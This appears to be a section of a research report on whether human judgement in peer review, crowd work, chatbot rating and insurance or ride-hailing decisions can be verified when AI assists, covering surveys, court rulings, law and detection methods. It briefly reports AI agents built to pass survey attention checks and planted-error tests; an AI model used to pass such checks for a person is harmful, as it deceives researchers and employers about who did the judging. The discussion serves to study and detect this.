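Many respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to provide an approved model and log how reviewers use it. The AAAI-26 conference had already done part of this by producing AI reviews itself. King and Worthington report that it added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system was much better at finding scientific weaknesses than a simple AI-generated review. Authors and area chairs could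 tell from the label which review came from the AI, but not whether the human reviewers had also used a model.

The experiment at NeurIPS 2026 comes closer to what the survey respondents suggested. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, to use a model built into the reviewing website with little guidance, or to use the same model with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which of the three conditions each reviewer was in. The website logs the reviewers' full exchanges with the model and their final reviews. NeurIPS has not yet published results.

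These logs should be much better evidence of what AI contributed than anything ICML collected. Researchers will be able to separate a request to correct grammar from a request to find the paper's main weakness. They can then check whether the weakness in the model's response appears in the final review. They can also compare reviews by the same person under different conditions, which reduces the effect of some reviewers being harsher than others.

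The experiment includes only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part, and people who know someone will read their requests may behave better than usual. NeurIPS replaces all identities with random codes, so the logs are useful for research but not for enforcing a rule. Like any writing log, the logs don't include what a reviewer asks another chatbot.

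## Human raters and human sign-off: can the human's share of the judging be checked?

Many jobs that depend on human judgement produce only a rating, a choice or an approval, without the prose that a peer review gives someone to examine. Suppose Marta and Jonas are both hired to compare pairs of chatbot answers. Marta reads a pair and chooses the first answer. Jonas gives the same pair to a model, which also picks the first, and he clicks that. The two clicks are identical, so no detector, watermark test or authorship method can tell them apart. Evidence of who did the judging has to come from elsewhere, such as how long each person took or how they do on test cases with known answers.

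### Survey respondents and crowd workers

Researchers often pay people on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific to answer surveys, label data or summarise texts. The best-known early estimate of AI use in this work comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid MTurk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They then trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and summaries by ChatGPT, and ran it on the workers' summaries. Depending on the threshold, it classified 33% to 46% of them as AI-written.

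This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from only 46 summaries by 44 workers, so the confidence intervals for the two thresholds run from 20% to 61%. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for language models.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more typical survey in summer 2025, asking 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged respondents as suspected model users for, among other things, copying text out of the survey and pasting in text from elsewhere, or for admitting they had used a model. On the five-minute version, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They couldn't confirm individual cases. They didn't try to separate people who had a model write their answers from people who had it tidy up their grammar, because researchers can't tell these uses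 apart.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses much more direct evidence, the ChatGPT histories and Prolific work records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers matched the times in the two sets of records to see what these people had asked ChatGPT while working on 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had answered a question or materially contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions.

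| Study | Platform and period | Evidence | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, 2023 | Classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, 2025 | Pasting and admissions | 83.7% of respondents |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Pasting and admissions | 8% of respondents |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

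The 1% is an average across more than 127,000 studies, so AI use could still be common in particular tasks. It also applies only to Prolific. It may be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services and didn't donate those histories. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a frequent ChatGPT user.

People also used AI for tasks other than writing. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference. Prolific's AI detector checks only free-text answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same rate as for the rest. Sehgal and colleagues knew the payment decision for 60 submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI, and researchers had approved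 all 60.

Asking workers directly would have revealed little of this AI use. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, about 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. A version of the question that concealed individual answers raised the estimate only to 14%. Among the 408 workers with chat histories, 68% had used AI on a study. The groups differ, but about 63% of the survey sample also used ChatGPT weekly. If those people behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole survey sample would have used AI on a study. Part of the gap may be because the 408 had done more work, averaging about 1,750 submissions each.

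Researchers who suspect AI use mostly rely on how an answer reads. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of their style. Researchers can't use style to judge an answer that is only a number from 1 to 10. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) found that free-text answers distinguished people from AI agents much better than ratings or response times did.

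Such agents can complete a whole survey without a person, but they don't yet seem to be common, according to a 2026 study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, though an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous.

### People hired to rate AI models

AI developers pay people for their own preferences when they hire them to compare or criticise chatbot responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

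For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. All three said that reviewers had instructions not to use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One claimed to see AI use "all the time", though this is only an impression. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

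Mercor also requires contractors to install time-tracking software, according to Futurism, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report. A Mercor spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models.

Other contractors check the raters' work, and Cox obtained some of these checkers' instructions. The checkers mustn't use AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and consider the overall pattern. They also mustn't tell raters what made them suspicious, in case the raters learn to hide it. This makes it hard for an innocent rater to answer the accusation, and there are no published figures on how often the checkers are wrong. Most of the signs appear only in written comments, so Jonas would show few of them if he wrote his own comments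 but let a model choose the ratings.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI wouldn't guarantee human judgement. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor used no AI for those ratings, but had either not evaluated the responses or reported the opposite of what they thought.

### When "human" ratings come partly from a model

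Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how AI suggestions affect human ratings. They had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some people saw a model's suggested labels and others didn't. Those who saw suggestions largely accepted them, which changed how often each label appeared in the results. They rated the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI.

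Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as the correct answers in a test of language models. The models scored significantly higher against the AI-assisted labels than against labels by people working alone.

A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose people working alone choose the same label as a model in 70% of cases. If they copy the model in a random 30% of cases and judge the rest themselves, they will agree with it in

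0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%

of cases. The model's measured accuracy has gone up by nine percentage points, though the model is the same.

Agreement between the raters goes up too. If two people agree on 60% of cases when working alone, and each independently copies the same model 30% of the time, they will agree on about 68%. Researchers usually treat higher agreement as a sign of better data, so ratings that contain less human judgement would score better on a standard quality check.

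Some of the change might be an improvement, because a suggestion can draw attention to a theme the reader missed. But the labels no longer show what people would have chosen by themselves, which a developer needs to know when testing a model against human judgement. In training, a model's preferences could also pass into its successor. If the model Jonas consults favours long answers, training on his ratings will make the new chatbot write long answers, whether or not people like them.

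The usual tests may not reveal that AI supplied some of the human ratings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested reward models trained on partly corrupted preference labels. The signal the models provided fell by half only once between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were corrupted, but a standard measure of their accuracy hardly changed. These proportions wouldn't carry over directly to AI-supplied ratings, which often match what the person would have chosen anyway. Still, the result suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a stable accuracy score as evidence that its human ratings came from humans.

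AI help with survey responses can shrink or inflate a study's results. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced a treatment's measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which AI help with 4.4% of responses inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

### Cigna's doctors and Uber's reviewers

People also sign off on decisions that software has proposed. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*, investigated how an American health insurer handled some of its claims. An algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches.

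Internal documents obtained by ProPublica, the reporters' news organisation, showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying "We literally click and submit". The doctor said that 50 denials took 10 seconds.

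At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take a total of 100 hours. In that time, the doctors could have given careful five-minute reviews to 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. The timing alone shows that they can't have read most of the patients' files, whatever they say about how they worked. It doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since some mismatches may have been obvious.

The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members sued the company in California, accusing it of breaking state rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna says it uses the algorithm to verify coding. The algorithm only matched diagnoses with procedures, which doesn't require a language model. But the same timing records could show that a doctor approved a language model's decisions without reading them.

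In the Netherlands, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola demanded information about automated decisions that affected them. Some had lost their Uber accounts because the company had concluded that they were committing fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the algorithms' decisions. A lower court accepted this defence, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023, in three linked judgments. The appeal judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated (Turner, 2023).

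The case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there had been no personal contact with the drivers whose accounts Uber closed. A reviewer who never asks for the driver's side has less to weigh against the algorithm's conclusion, though the lack of contact doesn't prove that nobody examined the evidence. The judges only had to decide whether the human part of each decision was more than negligible, not what percentage it was.

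Outsiders can check how much of the judging a human did only if they can see how the company made its decisions. According to Eurofound, an EU agency, a court ruled that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions.

### What the law counts as human involvement

The Dutch case depended on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. This wording gives companies an incentive to end the process with a person who approves everything, so that they can say the decision wasn't solely automated. BDK Advokati's commentary on the case, *Uber judgment*, concludes that human intervention can't be merely symbolic and that the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence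 to change the decision.

British law now explicitly defines a solely automated decision, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, as one an organisation makes with "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. So whether a human was meaningfully involved now tends to determine which safeguards the person affected is entitled to, rather than whether the decision was lawful.

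The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, opened a consultation on draft guidance in March 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO expects human involvement to be active and genuine when employers use automated tools to recruit staff. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A Cigna doctor might have had that authority, but 1.2 seconds is too short for active involvement.

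Many organisations seem to fall short of this standard. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These requirements ensure that someone could exercise judgement, but they don't show that anyone did so in a particular case.

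The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, and the system's logs must identify those people. The log would contain both names even if they had confirmed the match without looking at the photographs.

None of these laws sets a minimum percentage of human judgement. An organisation that wants to check or show that its reviewers are really involved needs evidence of how they work.

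### Time records and override rates

Timing is useful mainly for showing that a proper review didn't happen. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but someone who takes ten minutes may have spent them asking a model or doing something else. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers had expected suspected AI users to be faster. A rule that removed the fastest respondents would have missed most of the suspected AI users.

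Schroeder and colleagues also found no time saving. People who saw text suggestions from GPT-4 took 78 seconds per quote in the main experiment, compared with 54 seconds for people who worked alone. They probably spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. An employer who looked only at timing might have concluded that the people with suggestions were thinking harder.

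An override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that a reviewer changes. In a small batch, a rate of zero can be weak evidence that the reviewer approves everything without looking, because a conscientious reviewer may also change nothing. Suppose an AI makes the right decision in 98% of cases, and a conscientious reviewer catches 70% of its errors and never changes a correct decision. She will override 1.4% of its decisions on average. In a batch of 50, she will override none about half the time. In a batch of 500, the chance that she overrides none is less than 1 in 1,000, so a rate of zero would be strong evidence that the reviewer wasn't conscientious.

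That conclusion depends on knowing how often the AI is wrong, and the employer may be relying on the reviewer to find that out. If the AI made only one error in 1,000 decisions, even an excellent reviewer would almost never override it. A target for overrides wouldn't solve the problem, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

### Planted errors

The employer can avoid having to guess the AI's error rate by adding errors of its own. Suppose it slips ten wrong decisions into the reviewer's ordinary work, and she approves all of them. If she really catches 70% of errors, she has a 30% chance of missing each one. The probability that she misses all ten is

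0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. She almost certainly doesn't catch 70% of errors like these.

The calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent tests. If they all involve one obscure billing rule that she has never heard of, they are closer to a single test, and missing all ten is much less surprising. The result also doesn't show why she missed them. She may have approved the decisions without opening the files, or read every file without understanding it. The employer must correct the planted errors before any of them affects a real patient.

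Reviewers can answer easy test questions correctly and still rely on AI in harder cases. Schroeder and colleagues included test quotes in a labelling task, using ones that nearly everyone in an earlier group had labelled the same way. People failed 11.6% of these tests across all conditions. Seeing AI suggestions made no significant difference to that rate, but it strongly influenced how people labelled the other quotes.

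Catching planted errors stops being evidence that a person looked if AI can catch them too. Suppose the reviewer hands each file to a second model, which catches 95% of the planted errors. That model has a 60% chance of catching all ten, whereas a person who catches 70% has only about a 3% chance. A perfect score would then be about 21 times as probable if the reviewer had delegated the work as if she had done it herself. The employer would know that the decisions were being checked well, but not whether a person had judged them. That may be enough if it cares only about accuracy.

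AI can already pass many of the checks that survey researchers use. According to CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, an AI agent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. Attention checks are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the threat to survey research. One of these critics works for Prolific, which also recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

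Some checks still screen out most AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, but only 17% of AI agents did. However, such a check shows that a person is present, not that the person does the judging. Jonas could watch the video, answer the question correctly and then ask a model for every rating.

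Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of their suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. This is puzzling because all three chatbots that the researchers tried got it right. Perhaps these respondents used a model for the written answers but clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If so, their wrong answers reflect carelessness in the part they did without AI.

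A question with no right answer can sometimes be more revealing. Xu and Malkin asked respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, while only one of the other respondents did. Alan Turing was the most popular choice among the 16. This is a good clue about a group, but it would be unfair to withhold someone's pay because of such an answer. The method also depends on the answers that particular models tend to give, which may change with the next version.

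### Explanations, and judgements recorded first

An employer could ask reviewers to explain some of their decisions in person. But a reviewer who relied on AI may have studied its reasons, and an honest one may have forgotten their own, as can also happen when students are questioned about an essay. Forgetting is a bigger problem for raters, who may make hundreds of similar choices in a week.

People may not even know which choice was theirs. Wu ran a study of choice blindness, in which a researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected. Participants compared pieces of unfamiliar text, much as people who rate chatbots do, and failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Someone who doesn't notice a swap may defend a choice they never made. How well a person explains a decision is therefore weak evidence of whether they made it themselves or made it for the reasons they give.

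Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's answer provides much better evidence and keeps the answer from influencing that first judgement. ICML 2026 suggested this order to its reviewers but didn't collect the first versions. Suppose a reviewer decides 100 cases alone and agrees with the AI on 80. After seeing the AI's answers, she switches to them in 15 of the other 20. Her final decisions match the AI's in 95 cases, which might look like blind approval. The earlier record shows that she reached the same answer independently in 80 cases and deferred to the AI in 15.

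It doesn't show whether she was right to defer. The AI may have pointed out something she had missed, or she may have assumed it knew better. To tell which happened, the employer would have to check the 15 cases against the correct answers, where these exist, or ask her to write down what changed her mind.

If a reviewer has to record every judgement before she sees the AI's answer, she does the whole job herself and the AI saves her little time. Hiding the AI's answer in only a random sample of cases takes less of her time. If she agrees with the AI in 80% of those cases and in 98% of the cases where she sees its answer, then seeing it shifts her decision towards the AI's in roughly 18 of every 100 cases. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues made the same comparison, but between people who worked with suggestions and others who worked without them.

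Both methods assume that the reviewer's first judgement is her own. If she consults another chatbot before recording it, her answers may match the employer's AI even when its answer is hidden, and she will look more independent than she is. Like a writing log, the record leaves out anything she does on another device. The employer could have her decide the cases with hidden answers in a supervised room with no other devices, but she may work more carefully there than at her own desk.
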